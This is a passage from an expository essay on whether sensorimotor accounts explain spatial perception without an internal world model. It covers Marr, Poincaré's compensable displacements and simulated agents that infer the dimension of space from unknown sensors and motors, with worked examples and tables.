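# Can sensorimotor accounts explain spatial perception without an internal world model?

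## The question and the ideas behind it

On a sensorimotor account of perception, perceiving consists in knowing how one's sensory input changes as one moves. Psychologists and philosophers proposed such accounts as alternatives to the more common view that the brain builds a model of the surroundings from sensory signals. Space is a hard case for both. Someone who sees a cup on a table sees it at some distance and in some direction, which seems to require the brain to keep a record of where the cup is. Sensorimotor theorists think that a perceiver can manage without such a record, or at least without the kind that most vision scientists have had in mind.

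The brain has no direct contact with the cup. It receives only nerve impulses, and an impulse from the eye is the same sort of event as one from the ear or the fingertip. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, state the problem for a "naive agent", which starts with only uninterpreted sensory inputs and motor outputs and has no knowledge of its body, its sensors or space. The question is what in those signals could show such an agent that places exist at all.

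O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, compare the brain to engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a monster scrambles the connections in the control cable. The lights and dials stop making sense, and the levers no longer do what they did. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons and watching what changes on the panel. From the structure of the changes, they can work out which controls drive the motors and which lights belong to sensors on the hull or on the robot arms. A naive agent's task is somewhat harder, because it lacks the engineers' prior knowledge of what a hull, an arm and an ocean are.

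### Seeing as building a description

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the classic statement of the orthodox answer in *Vision* (1982). For Marr, to see is "to know what is where by looking". If people know what is where, he argues, their brains must somehow be able to represent that information. An internal representation here means a state inside an agent that stands for something else, that the agent can use when that thing is absent, and that can be wrong.

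In Marr's theory, vision begins with an array of light intensities at the retina and derives three descriptions from it in turn. The "primal sketch" marks edges, blobs and other changes of intensity in the image. The "2½-D sketch" gives the orientation and rough distance of visible surfaces relative to the viewer. The "3-D model" describes each object's shape in coordinates centred on the object, so the description stays the same when the viewer walks round it. Marr became convinced that vision delivers shape partly through a lecture by Elizabeth Warrington on people with damage to the left parietal lobe. Many of them could not name an object or say what it was for, but they could show that they had grasped its shape, even when they saw it from an odd angle.

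The three stages rest on an argument that any rival account has to answer. The psychologist James Gibson had held that the senses simply pick up relations in the light that stay constant as an observer moves. Marr replied that Gibson "vastly underrated the sheer difficulty" of detecting them, and that saying the information is in the light does not explain how anyone extracts it. The same objection applies to sensorimotor accounts, which also rely on regularities being available for the observer to pick up.

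Parts of Marr's scheme are now disputed. Shimon Ullman, in a foreword to the 2010 edition, notes that later studies challenged the central role of the 3-D models and that computer vision had mostly turned to recognizing objects by their possible appearances. Edelman objects that a natural scene does not come divided into the discrete, nameable objects that a list of "what" and "where" would need. These objections concern which descriptions the brain builds, and both critics still accept that it builds some.

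### Seeing as a way of acting

O'Regan and Noë give up the internal world model, or come close. On their account, to see is to explore the surroundings with a mastery of the relevant sensorimotor dependencies. A sensorimotor dependency, which they call a "sensorimotor contingency", is a regular way in which sensory input changes with movement. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, gives the example of a sponge, whose softness people can feel only by squeezing it.

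Some of these dependencies come from the sense organ. When the eye rotates, the image slides and distorts across the curved retina in a way that depends on the size of the movement and on the eye's optics. The image flows outward when the body moves forward and inward when it moves back, and it goes blank during a blink. Blinks and eye movements don't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and stepping towards the source makes the sound louder with little change in frequency. O'Regan and Noë think these differences distinguish seeing from hearing, so their explanation doesn't require a special property of the optic nerve.

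Other dependencies come from the object. The eye sees only the front of a solid object, whose hidden parts appear as one walks round it and whose image shrinks with distance, whereas a hand can close round the same object and feel most of it at once. People who have always been able to see hardly notice these rules, but people who gain their sight late do. O'Regan and Noë cite one patient who was surprised that a round coin looked elliptical when turned, and a boy of 13 or 14, treated in the 1720s, who could not understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket.

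One of their examples matters more than the rest for the mathematics that came later. Suppose an eye looks at a straight line whose ends stay out of view, and moves along it. Every receptor that lay on the image of the line before the movement still lies on it afterwards, so the stimulation does not change. This holds whatever the eye is like. If someone scrambled the optic nerve or crumpled the retina, the line would produce an unrecognizable pattern of activity, but that pattern would still stay the same under that movement. An agent could therefore detect straightness as an invariance without knowing how its sensors code anything.

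"Mastery" of such laws means know-how. O'Regan and Noë illustrate it with a guided missile. When the missile turns left, the target's image slides right, and when the missile slows, the image shrinks. A working guidance system is "tuned to" these relations, while a broken one still registers the camera's pictures but can't use them. People have similar know-how about curved surfaces. Nobody can list the ways in which the image of a convex surface deforms as the eyes move over it, yet anyone who puts on glasses with a new prescription sees the world distort for a while when the head moves. The perceiver must also be exercising this mastery at the time and, for full visual awareness, using it in thought and planning. For example, a driver deep in conversation steers by the traffic ahead without being aware that the car in front is red.

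A perceiver with this know-how seems not to need an internal copy of the scene, because the details stay in the world and an eye movement can retrieve any of them when needed. O'Regan and Noë describe the world as its own representation, or an "outside memory", and note the similarity to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's dictum that the world is its own best model. They borrow an analogy with a refrigerator light to explain why people feel that they see the whole scene at once. The light seems to be always on because it is on whenever one opens the door to check, and the scene seems to be seen all at once because each detail is there whenever one looks for it.

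The idea prompted a series of experiments on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in plain view. O'Regan, Ronald Rensink and their colleagues showed people pictures of natural scenes in which a large object repeatedly shifted, changed colour, or disappeared and came back. Normally such a change makes a local flicker that draws attention to the spot. The experimenters masked the flicker by flashing a brief disturbance over the whole picture, by timing the change to coincide with an eye movement or a blink, or by scattering decoy "mudsplashes" elsewhere. Many observers then had great trouble finding the change, and some missed it while looking straight at it. O'Regan and Noë also cite older work in a flight simulator, in which two of eight experienced commercial pilots, busy with a guidance display on the windshield, twice landed straight through an airliner parked on the runway.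 In other experiments they cite, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues left the same array of symbols on a screen for up to 350 searches and changed only the target. People searched no more efficiently at the end than at the beginning.

These data count strongly against a detailed inner picture that the observer can consult at will. They do not rule out thinner representations. An observer might store the rough layout of a scene, or might store the earlier picture and never compare it with the later one. The data also have little to do with space as such, because someone who misses a jacket turning from blue to green may still know where the jacket is. O'Regan and Noë say that they do not offer the data as a test of the theory in the ordinary sense, since they are proposing a general framework.

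They also deny less than the slogan about the world suggests. They accept that neural processes explain why nobody notices the blind spot, and object only to describing those processes as filling in an internal picture. When they discuss how people locate and grasp things, they allow that the brain may hold "a distributed representation that mixes sensory and motor information", which could supply the knowledge of dependencies that their theory requires. Readers have disagreed ever since over whether that knowledge is a bodily skill or another kind of representation.

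### Poincaré on changes that movement can undo

None of this explains how an agent gets from sensorimotor dependencies to space. O'Regan and Noë point to an older source here, the mathematician Henri Poincaré, and quote the remark that to localize an object is to represent to oneself the movements that would be necessary to reach it. (The word "represent" is Poincaré's, though what one represents is muscular sensations and not positions.)

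Poincaré (1902), in *Science and Hypothesis*, argues that no single sensation contains space. The image on the retina is bounded and uneven, sharp in the middle and poor at the edge. Muscular sensations don't contain space either, because each muscle has its own, and a space made of them would have as many dimensions as the body has muscles. Poincaré concludes that the idea of space comes from the laws by which sensations follow one another.

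The agent first sorts changes in sensation by their source. Some are voluntary and come with the feeling of muscles at work, which is part of proprioception, the sense of one's own posture and movement. The others are involuntary, and the agent attributes them to the world.

Some sensory changes caused by the environment are compensable, meaning that the agent can cancel them by moving. Terekhov and O'Regan give the simplest case. When a red ball moves a metre away, its image on the retina changes, and the agent can restore the old image by walking a metre in the same direction. If the ball had turned blue instead, walking would not have brought the red back. Poincaré proposed that compensable changes are the ones people call changes of place, and that the rest are changes of state.

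In *The Value of Science*, Poincaré (1907) distinguishes displacements from other changes by whether the viewer can restore the original sensations by moving. Suppose a sphere with one blue half and one red half turns, so that the viewer sees blue and then red. A round vase of blue liquid that turns red in a chemical reaction gives the viewer the same sensations in the same order. Only the first change is a displacement, because the viewer can walk round to the other side of the sphere and see blue again. If a sphere that is half yellow and half green makes the same turn, the change from yellow to green has nothing in common, as sensation, with the change from blue to red, but the two count as the same displacement because the same walk undoes both.

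A little notation shows why this could work for a naive agent. Write *S* for the sensory input, *M* for the motor command and *E* for the state of the environment. The sensorimotor law is the function *f* that gives the sensory input for each motor command and state of the environment:

*S* = *f*(*M*, *E*).

The agent does not know *f* in advance and has no access to *E*. When the ball moves, *E* becomes *E*′ and the input changes. The agent then tries other commands until it finds some *M*′ for which

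*f*(*M*′, *E*′) = *f*(*M*, *E*).

The agent only has to register that its input has returned to what it was, and which command brought it back. It doesn't need to know what the input means. If someone rewired the sensors by any fixed rule that kept different inputs different, every such equality would still hold, as it did for the straight line when the optic nerve was scrambled.

Poincaré sets three conditions for compensation. First, the object must have made a rigid displacement, meaning a shift or turn that leaves the distances between its parts unchanged. If it has bent or melted, the observer cannot restore the old impressions by moving, and in a world without solid bodies nobody would have arrived at geometry. Second, the observer's sense organs must also move as a whole. If the eye has shifted relative to the finger, the observer can recover the old view of an object or the old feel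 of it, but not both at once. Third, the observer must be able to move. Poincaré says there would be neither space nor geometry for a completely immovable being, since it could never tell an object that moved from one that merely changed.

Poincaré's argument also rests on an assumption that only experience can check. Two routes to the same spot may use different muscles and feel quite different, but he counts them as one displacement because both undo the same outside change. Suppose both routes undo the turn of the blue and red sphere, and the first also undoes the turn of the yellow and green one. Logic does not guarantee that the second route will work for the yellow and green sphere too, but in our world it does, at least approximately. If it didn't, sorting changes into changes of place and changes of state would serve no purpose, and there would be no notion of space to explain.

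Displacements form what mathematicians call a group. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one and then another always amounts to some operation in the collection, doing nothing counts as an operation, and every operation has one that undoes it. (In a chain of three, it must also make no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first.) Steps along a line form a group, since three steps right and then five left come to two steps left, and any step can be taken back. Turns in a plane form another, in which two quarter turns make a half turn. The two groups differ in structure, because four quarter turns bring a person back to the starting position, while repeating the same step along a line never does. When steps and turns mix, their order matters, so someone who steps forward and then turns left ends up in a different spot from someone who turns left and then steps forward.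 We can therefore learn much about a space from how movements combine, without knowing what they feel like, which is why Poincaré can call geometry the study of a group.

The displacements of a solid body form a group with six dimensions, three for shifts and three for turns. Space has only three dimensions, and Poincaré obtains them by treating series of movements as equivalent when they bring the same fingertip to the same point.

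Poincaré held that experience only partly determines the geometry an agent adopts. He imagines a world inside a sphere of radius *R*, where the absolute temperature at distance *r* from the centre is proportional to *R*² − *r*² and every body instantly expands or shrinks with the temperature. Travellers heading for the edge shrink, and so do their strides, so they never arrive and they take their world to be infinite. By our standards, objects there deform whenever they move. But the inhabitants' bodies deform by the same law, and if light bends suitably, they can still cancel the changes that moving objects cause by moving themselves. They would distinguish changes of place from changes of state, as we do, but their geometry would be non-Euclidean. What an agent learns from compensation therefore depends on its own body and the bodies around it. Poincaré added that the general concept of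 a group already exists in the mind, at least potentially, and that experience only guides the choice of the most useful group. A learner that fits his description is therefore not quite a blank slate, and neither is an artificial agent programmed to look for compensations.

Jean Nicod, a French philosopher, took the project further. According to *Interpretation, Logic and Philosophy*, a 2021 paper on Nicod's geometry, he had worked under Bertrand Russell in Cambridge during the First World War and died in 1924, at 30. In his doctoral thesis, on geometry in the sensible world, he set out to construct geometries from the data of perception and to identify the relations among sensations that each would need. One construction uses only two relations, succession in time and overall resemblance. According to Terekhov and O'Regan, Nicod showed that sequences in time can fix the topology of space,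 meaning which places adjoin which, without any notion of distance. For example, if someone always feels the draught in the hall between smelling the kitchen and smelling the garden, then the hall lies between them. Terekhov and O'Regan also take from Nicod the notion of a "sensible" displacement, one defined wholly within the agent's own sensory world. After Nicod, this research lapsed for decades, until people working on artificial intelligence and robots revived it.

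### Three questions that often go together

Much of the argument about sensorimotor accounts fails to separate three questions: how an agent acquires spatial knowledge, what that knowledge consists of, and whether the agent needs it to act. Answering one does not settle the others. Someone could accept everything Poincaré says about learning through movement and still agree with Marr that the result is a description stored in the head. O'Regan and Noë's claim that perceiving rests on know-how addresses the second question, and could be true even if all of that know-how were innate.

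One question is whether spatial perception needs a world model, an internal representation of the environment. Often the dispute is about something narrower, a transition model, which predicts the next state of the environment from its present state and an action. Marr, the leading advocate of internal descriptions, thought it "extremely unlikely" that a housefly has any explicit representation of the visual world around it. In his account, when the fly pursues another fly, the turning force of its wings depends on the angle of the target in its visual field and on how fast that angle is changing. It lands when the visual field expands quickly enough. Marr therefore accepted that some skilled movement through space happens without internal descriptions, and the disagreement is over how far that extends.

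Poincaré did not fully explain how a being could acquire geometry. He could explain why compensation works, but only in terms that assume geometry, and he said that a being without geometry would simply find out by trying that it works. Experiments would also show such a being that displacements have six dimensions, but he said describing them would be easy but rather long, and did not do it. Nearly a century later, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal gave a simulated agent a procedure for counting the dimensions of space.

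## Working out the dimension of space from unknown sensors and muscles

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) suggested in *Is There Something Out There?* that notions such as body, space and object could come from the brain trying to account for the link between its outputs and inputs with only a few parameters. In support, they gave a procedure by which a simulated organism, whose brain has arbitrary connections to its sensors and muscles, can find the dimension of the group of rigid displacements in the space around it. An organism that can shift and turn freely in three dimensions should get six, corresponding to Poincaré's three shifts and three turns.

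*Perception of the structure of the physical world*, by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, followed up the letter in the NIPS 2003 proceedings. It sets out the mathematics more rigorously and tries a more robust version of the procedure on a virtual rat.

In both cases the algorithm is in the position of a naive agent. The follow-up writes the sensorimotor law as *φ*, where the previous section had *f*, with *S* again for the sensory input, *M* for the motor command and *E* for the unseen state of the environment:

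*S* = *φ*(*M*, *E*).

The law has two stages. The command puts the body into a posture, and the posture and the environment together determine the input. The algorithm is not given either stage.

### What survives a change of code

If the algorithm has no information about its sensors, it can use only facts that would be the same with different sensors. Philipona and colleagues identified those facts.

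Consider all the possible pairs of a command and an environment, and a one-to-one rearrangement *g* of those pairs. Some rearrangements make no difference to the input:

*φ*(*g*(*M*, *E*)) = *φ*(*M*, *E*) for every *M* and *E*.

The set of all such rearrangements is called Γ(*φ*). Any rewiring of the sensors that keeps different inputs different preserves these equalities and creates no new ones, so the agent's Γ stays the same.

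Conversely, two laws with the same Γ differ only by a change of code. Take two pairs, such as one command in a dark room and another command in a lit one. Swapping only these two pairs belongs to Γ exactly when they give the same input. Γ therefore determines which pairs give the same input, but not what that input is. Two laws with the same Γ must group the pairs in the same way, so they can differ only in the input assigned to each group. Γ therefore captures everything in the sensorimotor law that does not depend on the code.

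Philipona and colleagues give the example of a light sensor of unknown design in a world with a single small lamp. The readings depend heavily on the sensor, but any sensor gives equal readings at equal distances from the lamp, so the concentric spheres of equal reading are a feature of the scene. Similarly, O'Regan and Noë's straight line looks unchanged to an eye moving along it, whatever the eye's sensors are like.

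Most members of Γ are of no use to anyone, because they shuffle pairs about without any pattern. The follow-up therefore looks only for smooth families of transformations that act on the command and on the environment separately:

*φ*(*g*₁(*M*), *g*₂(*E*)) = *φ*(*M*, *E*).

This is Poincaré's compensation in symbols, with the environment changing by *g*₂ and the agent responding with *g*₁. Because the two act separately, the response that compensates for a change cannot depend on what the environment contains. Poincaré held that we learn from experience that our world works this way, whereas here it is part of the definition of what the algorithm looks for.

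### Three counts and a subtraction

The algorithm can count the independent compensations from small changes around one starting command *M*₀ and one starting environment *E*₀, without having to find them one at a time.

A smooth law is nearly linear over small changes. Twice the movement gives twice the change in the input, and the effects of two movements add up:

d*S* = (∂*φ*/∂*M*) d*M* + (∂*φ*/∂*E*) d*E*.

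The d*M* term is the agent's contribution to the change in input, and the d*E* term is the environment's. We need to count the independent changes. If one command raises the first sensory signal and another raises the second, a command that raises both adds no independent change, because the agent could get the same effect by combining the other two. An agent with hundreds of muscles may therefore have only a few independent ways of changing its input.

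The procedure then runs as follows. The opening step comes from the *Documentation* of a public reimplementation of the letter.

1. Hold the motor command fixed while the environment changes, and discard every signal that stays constant. Those signals are proprioceptive, since they depend only on the body.
2. Issue many slightly different commands while the environment is still, and count the independent changes in the remaining signals. Call the result *b*, for body.
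3. Hold the command fixed while the environment changes in many small ways, and count again. Call the result *e*.
4. Pool the two sets of changes and count the independent ones in the whole collection. Call the result *j*, for joint.
5. Calculate *b* + *e* − *j*.

The subtraction works for the same reason that a floor and a wall meet in a line. The floor and the wall each have two independent directions, but the room has only three, so they must share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 direction. Similarly, *b* + *e* − *j* is the number of independent changes that both the agent and the environment can produce. When the environment produces one of these changes, the agent can compensate by making the opposite movement, which restores its old input.

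In step 4, the reimplementation varies the body and the environment together and counts the dimensions of the resulting changes. The follow-up instead combines the changes from steps 2 and 3. The two methods agree when the changes are small enough, because the effects then add.

Singular value decomposition is the usual tool for counting independent changes in real data. It describes a table of changes using perpendicular directions and gives the amount of variation along each one, called its singular value. A direction in which the input never changes should have a singular value of zero, but rounding errors and slight curvature make it slightly positive. The algorithm therefore divides each value by the next smaller one, finds the largest ratio, and treats the values below that gap as zero.

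### A flat eye and two lights

A small example shows all of this without a computer. An eye sits in a plane with two lights. It can shift left or right, shift forwards or back, turn, and widen or narrow its pupil. For each light, the eye registers two numbers, which give how far the light is to the right of the eye and how far ahead of it. A fifth number gives the overall brightness, which in this example depends only on the pupil. The eye has no information about what any of the five numbers means.

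Put one light a single unit to the right of the eye and the other a single unit ahead, and list the numbers in the order right and ahead for one light, right and ahead for the other, then brightness. Small movements by the agent have these effects:

- Shifting right by *s* changes the input by (−*s*, 0, −*s*, 0, 0).
- Shifting forwards by *s* changes it by (0, −*s*, 0, −*s*, 0).
- Turning left by a small angle *t* changes it by (0, −*t*, *t*, 0, 0).
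- Widening the pupil changes it by (0, 0, 0, 0, *p*).

No combination of three of these gives the fourth, so *b* = 4. Each light can move in two directions, so *e* = 4. Together, the eye and the lights can change all five numbers independently, so *j* = 5. The dimension is therefore 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, which is correct for rigid displacements in a plane because they consist of two shifts and one turn.

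One of the agent's four changes, the change to the pupil, is not compensable because moving the lights does not affect the brightness. One of the environment's four changes is not compensable either, because no eye movement can bring the lights back together once they have moved apart. The eye has therefore separated a change of shape from a change of place without having either concept.

The number depends on which changes the agent can compensate for. If the eye cannot turn, the count is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, because the agent can compensate only for shifts, even though the plane is the same. An eye that could not act at all would have *b* = 0 and *j* = *e*, which gives zero, consistent with Poincaré's remark about immovable beings.

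With the full eye but only one light, the count is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, which is wrong for a different reason. One light is not enough to distinguish all the eye's movements. If the light is to the right, a turn to the left makes it slide backwards, just as a step forwards does. The eye's three ways of moving have only two independent effects on the light's position. In three dimensions, an eye that registered positions in this way would need at least three lights that are not in a line, since a turn about the line through two lights leaves both where they are.

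An agent could solve the problem by repeating the comparison with the light in different places. When the light is two units away, the same turn moves it twice as far, while a step forwards has the same effect as before, so the agent can distinguish turning from stepping. But an agent that counts only around a single starting point can't use this method.

The agent would get the wrong dimension if it kept the proprioceptive signals. Suppose the eye also receives three numbers for its own position and angle. When a light moves and the eye follows it, the old view returns but the three posture signals do not, so the full input never returns to its earlier state. The count becomes 4 + 4 − 8 = 0, and the agent finds no spatial dimensions.

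The most awkward variation lets the lights dim. If both lights can fade together, the agent can compensate by widening its pupil, and the count rises to 4 + 5 − 5 = 4, even though the plane hasn't changed. The procedure counts changes the agent can compensate for, and it cannot separate out the one that has nothing to do with place.

| Agent and environment | *b* | *e* | *j* | *b* + *e* − *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
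| Eye that shifts, turns and has a pupil; two lights | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| The same eye, unable to turn | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| The full eye with one light | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The full eye, posture signals kept; two lights | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| The full eye; two lights on a dimmer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

### The letter's organisms

*Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* specifies the three organisms in the reimplementation of the 2003 letter. The simplest has an arm with four joints and two eyes. Each joint has four proprioceptive sensors, and each eye has 20 photosensors that respond to light from all directions. The motor command has 40 numbers, which the program scrambles with random matrices and nonlinear functions before they reach the joints and eyes. The environment consists of three lights of fixed brightness, and a photosensor's response to each light falls off with the square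 of the distance.

The other two organisms have ten joints, four eyes and five lights, and the lights vary in brightness. One has a reflex that adjusts each pupil to keep the total light in the eye constant. The other controls its own pupils, which, according to the code's comments, should add a dimension to the compensable changes, because the organism can now cancel a change in brightness. This is the dimmer problem from the flat eye. If "what the organism will call physical space", in the letter's phrase, is whatever it can compensate for, this organism should count seven dimensions, though space accounts for only six of them.

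The reimplementation doesn't reproduce these numbers. The simplest organism should have *b* = 12, because each of its two eyes has three coordinates for position and three for orientation, and *e* = 9, for three lights in three dimensions. With six compensable changes, *j* should be 15. The sample run in the code's documentation instead gives 10 + 5 − 11 = 4. For the organism that controls its pupils, it gives 9 + 5 − 4 = 10, which is impossible because combining two sets of changes can't leave fewer independent changes than either set had alone.

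These failures are in the reimplementation and do not refute the letter, but they suggest that the estimate is delicate. The program varies its commands by about one part in a hundred million and passes them through functions that flatten out for large values, so some of the effects may be too small for the computer to register. Philipona and colleagues wrote in the follow-up that their earlier method of estimating the body's contribution had needed "an unrealistic level of accuracy".

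### The virtual rat

The follow-up's organism is the head of a rat with three senses. Each of its two eyes has 40 light-sensitive cells scattered at random over a flat retina, behind a lens, a pupil and eyelids. Each ear has one loudness sensor, which is most sensitive to sounds from straight ahead. Four whiskers on each side of the jaw stick to an object on contact and signal how far it has pulled them from their resting position. The program mixes these 80 + 2 + 8 = 90 signals through a random matrix into 300 inputs, so that no input belongs to any one sense.

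The motor side has 300 outputs, which another random matrix combines into 16 control parameters. Six of them set the position and orientation of the head. Each eye has five more: three for the direction of gaze, one for the pupil and one for the eyelids. The environment consists of nine light sources, each free to move in three dimensions.

The algorithm first moved the rat while the lights stayed still and found 14 independent changes, two fewer than the number of control parameters. This is correct because narrowing the pupil and lowering the eyelids both just reduce the light entering the eye, so the rat cannot tell them apart by their effects. The algorithm then held the motor command fixed while the lights moved, and found 27 independent changes, three for each light. The two sets combined had 35 independent changes, so they share 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number for three-dimensional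 space.

The remaining changes are also accounted for. Eight of the rat's 14 changes cannot be compensated: for each eye, three in the direction of gaze and one in the amount of light. Of the lights' 27 changes, 21 alter their arrangement relative to one another. The pupils added no spurious dimension here because the lights could move but not fade.

To get a reliable estimate, Philipona and colleagues changed how the algorithm explores its body. The algorithm measures how fast the sensory input changes at the start of a movement, and uses each round of results to choose better movements for the next. The aim is to find movements and combinations of sensory inputs that pair off, so that each movement affects only one combination. The algorithm can then measure the size of each effect directly.

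This version also finds more than a number. Write *T*_M for the table of input changes that the body can produce and *T*_E for the table of those the environment can produce. The algorithm solves

*T*_M *λ*_M + *T*_E *λ*_E = 0,

where *λ*_M is a recipe for combining the body's changes and *λ*_E a recipe for combining the environment's. Each solution describes a movement and an environmental change whose effects cancel. There are 41 columns in the two tables together and 35 of them are independent, so there are six independent solutions. From each solution the algorithm can work back to a motor command that produces the movement.

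Philipona and colleagues call these six elementary movements "measuring rods", and their pictures of them are probably the most persuasive result in the paper. Random motor commands make the rat's head lurch while its eyes roll independently and its eyelids open and close. The commands that the algorithm found move the whole head rigidly. It found them without prior information that the rat had a head, or that six of its possible movements would keep the eyes, ears and whiskers in a fixed arrangement.

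### What the count depends on

The rat experiment conveniently keeps the lights still during the first stage and moves them in the second. An agent can tell when it is holding its own command fixed, but it cannot directly tell whether the environment is still while it moves. It could wait until its input is constant and then act quickly, hoping that nothing else moves in the meantime. If the lights drifted freely during the first stage, the algorithm would count their effects as the body's. The body's count *b* would rise to *j*, and *b* + *e* − *j* would equal *e*. The result would be 4 for the flat eye and 27 for the rat, a number that depends on how many lights there are and not on the dimension of space.

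The sensors must also carry enough information. The follow-up assumes that when the agent keeps still, different states of the environment always give different inputs, and that every small change in the environment affects the input. Suppose the flat eye registered only how far each light lay to the right. With one light to the right and one ahead as before, the calculation would give 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, because a step forwards would not change the eye's input. Invariance under a change of code guarantees the same answer only for sets of sensors that carry the same information, and this eye carries less than the original one.

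Unlike real bodies, the simulated rat has no delay between command and input. Philipona and colleagues say their approach would also apply to laws that vary over time, which they left out for simplicity. An animal would have to match each input with the earlier command that caused it. The linear approximation also fails when the input jumps, as it does when one object passes behind another or a whisker loses its grip.

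In *Space Dimension Perception from the Multimodal Sensorimotor Flow*, Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues simulated a head with two eyes and two ears and obtained 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. The method worked with visual signals, auditory signals or both, as one would hope from a method that ignores the sensory code. But it worked only for very small movements, which is its best-documented weakness.

Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, measured how small the movements must be. Their agent is a head with two eyes. The head and each eye can rotate about three axes, giving the body *b* = 9 degrees of freedom. The environment is three lights that slide over a sphere one metre in radius, centred on the head, giving it *e* = 6. The head cannot shift and the lights cannot leave the sphere, so the only compensable changes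 are the three rotations of the head. They ran 100 trials at each of several sizes of movement, from a millionth of a degree to ten degrees, with 1,000 movements for each count.

The singular value method did well with movements of a millionth of a degree and got steadily worse as they grew. At a tenth of a degree, it failed in most or all trials when the head moved. The simulated retina is one centimetre behind the lens, so turning the eye by a millionth of a degree moves the image across the retina by less than a fifth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom, which a real eye could not detect. Tiny movements keep the law linear, but the noise in any physical sensor would hide their effects. Movements large enough to detect make the data nonlinear.

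Laflaquière and colleagues therefore tried a method that can follow curved data. They flattened the data into spaces of one to 15 dimensions and looked for the fewest dimensions that would not badly distort the distances between neighbouring points. On its own, the method never found the right number when the head moved, and it found the right number for the environment only about 40 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the movements. It failed because some movements affected the input far more than others, which stretched the data into something like a long thin ribbon, and the method ignored the ribbon's width.

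They changed the agent's behaviour rather than rescaling the data afterwards, because rescaling magnifies noise along with the signal. After each round, the agent made larger movements in the directions that had affected its input least, and after ten rounds the data were more even. The combined method gave satisfactory results up to about a tenth of a degree, an improvement by a factor of about 100,000. They consider this a reasonable range for a robot. But the best-performing version still chose its movements by first exploring at a millionth of a degree, so it did not fully solve the problem.

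A physical test was less encouraging. In their work on the head with eyes and ears, Laflaquière and colleagues mounted a dummy head with microphones in realistic ears on a mechanical neck, and played white noise from a fixed source. Tilting the head should produce one independent change in the sound, rolling it should produce one, and doing both should produce two. They found two for tilting, one for rolling and three for both. They attributed the error to fairly large movements and noted that the count for both still equaled the sum of the other two. Because the noise source never moved, the experiment tested only the count of changes caused by the body's own movement and did not produce a dimension for space.

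The "naive" agent also starts with the right experiment for finding the dimension of space, supplied by its designers, although it has no information about its body or surroundings. The program specifies which signals are outputs and which are inputs, when to move and when to keep still, and what to add and subtract at the end.

### What the number six leaves open

Even a perfect count would not determine what kind of space the agent lives in. The rigid displacements of ordinary *n*-dimensional space form a group of dimension *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 1 for a line, 3 for a plane and 6 for three-dimensional space. To infer three dimensions from a count of six, the agent would have to assume that the compensable changes are the full set of translations and rotations in a space of this kind, and it has no grounds for assuming that.

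The count is ambiguous because different kinds of movement can give the same number, as the simulations already show. The flat eye gets three because it can shift in two directions and turn, while Laflaquière and colleagues' head gets three because it can rotate about three axes but cannot shift. An eye that could shift in three dimensions but never turn would also get three. Poincaré's travellers in their unevenly heated sphere would get six, as we do, although their geometry is not Euclidean.

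These cases differ in how the movements combine. In flat space, an agent that shifts right, forwards, left and back by equal amounts ends up where it started. If it steps forwards, turns left, steps back and turns right, it faces the same way as before but stands slightly to one side. The Lie bracket measures this difference for very small movements. In Euclidean space, it is zero for any two shifts and nonzero for turns about different axes through the same point. For the pupil and the dimmer, it is zero with every spatial movement, which would at least let the agent notice that this compensation is separate from the others.

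Philipona and colleagues showed how an agent could, in principle, calculate the bracket without interpreting its signals. It would repeat one elementary movement in many different states of the environment and record the effect on the input each time. From such records for two movements, it could work out what difference their order makes. The virtual rat did not do this. Its six movements are arbitrary mixtures of shifting and turning, and the algorithm could not separate the two. Philipona and colleagues open the paper by asking whether an algorithm could discover how to move in a straight line. The rat's algorithm could not, because a straight line requires a shift without a turn. They reported that they had begun successful experiments on the bracket, which would let the algorithm tell translations from rotations, and rotations about one centre from rotations about another.

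The rat has no map either. All its results concern small changes around one posture and one arrangement of lights, and it has no record of where any light is. Despite the name "measuring rods", it cannot measure distance, because the six movements have no common unit and each may combine a shift and a turn. It also does not group signals into objects. Philipona and colleagues describe extracting objects as their ultimate goal, and they leave open whether an agent could use the same methods to discover how its own body divides into joints.

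## From the dimension of space to displacement, position and distance

The virtual rat had no way to recognize places, relate them to one another or compare distances. Later researchers tried to give naive agents these abilities. Like the dimension count, their agents rely on an input coming back after a movement, but they also record which movements brought it back.

### Pairing muscle readings

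Terekhov and O'Regan begin *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* with an agent whose body is a tray. A muscle slides a single light sensor along the tray, and a proprioceptive cell gives a reading that depends on the sensor's position in some way unknown to the agent. The agent slides the sensor from end to end and records the light level at each muscle reading. Then the surroundings shift, and the agent scans again. Wherever a light level in the second scan matches one in the first, the agent pairs the two muscle readings. The list of pairs is a function, which they call *φ*. (It is a different function from the sensorimotor law, for which the previous section used the same letter.)

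Suppose the sensor can stop at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the muscle reading is the square of the position. The agent receives only the readings 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. Here are its records for two scenes, each of which shifts one position to the right between scans:

| Muscle reading | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light in scene A, before | 70 | 25 | 50 | 95 | 40 |
| Light in scene A, after | 30 | 70 | 25 | 50 | 95 |
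| Light in scene B, before | 60 | 15 | 80 | 35 | 55 |
| Light in scene B, after | 20 | 60 | 15 | 80 | 35 |

In scene A, the light level 70 moves from reading 0 to reading 1, and the level 25 moves from 1 to 4. The full set of pairs is 0→1, 1→4, 4→9 and 9→16. Scene B has different light levels but gives the same pairs. For a shift of one, *φ*(*p*) = (√*p* + 1)², whatever the scene contains. The readings change by 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the agent couldn't tell from the readings alone that these are all the same step. It can group them because a single shift of the scene produced all four.

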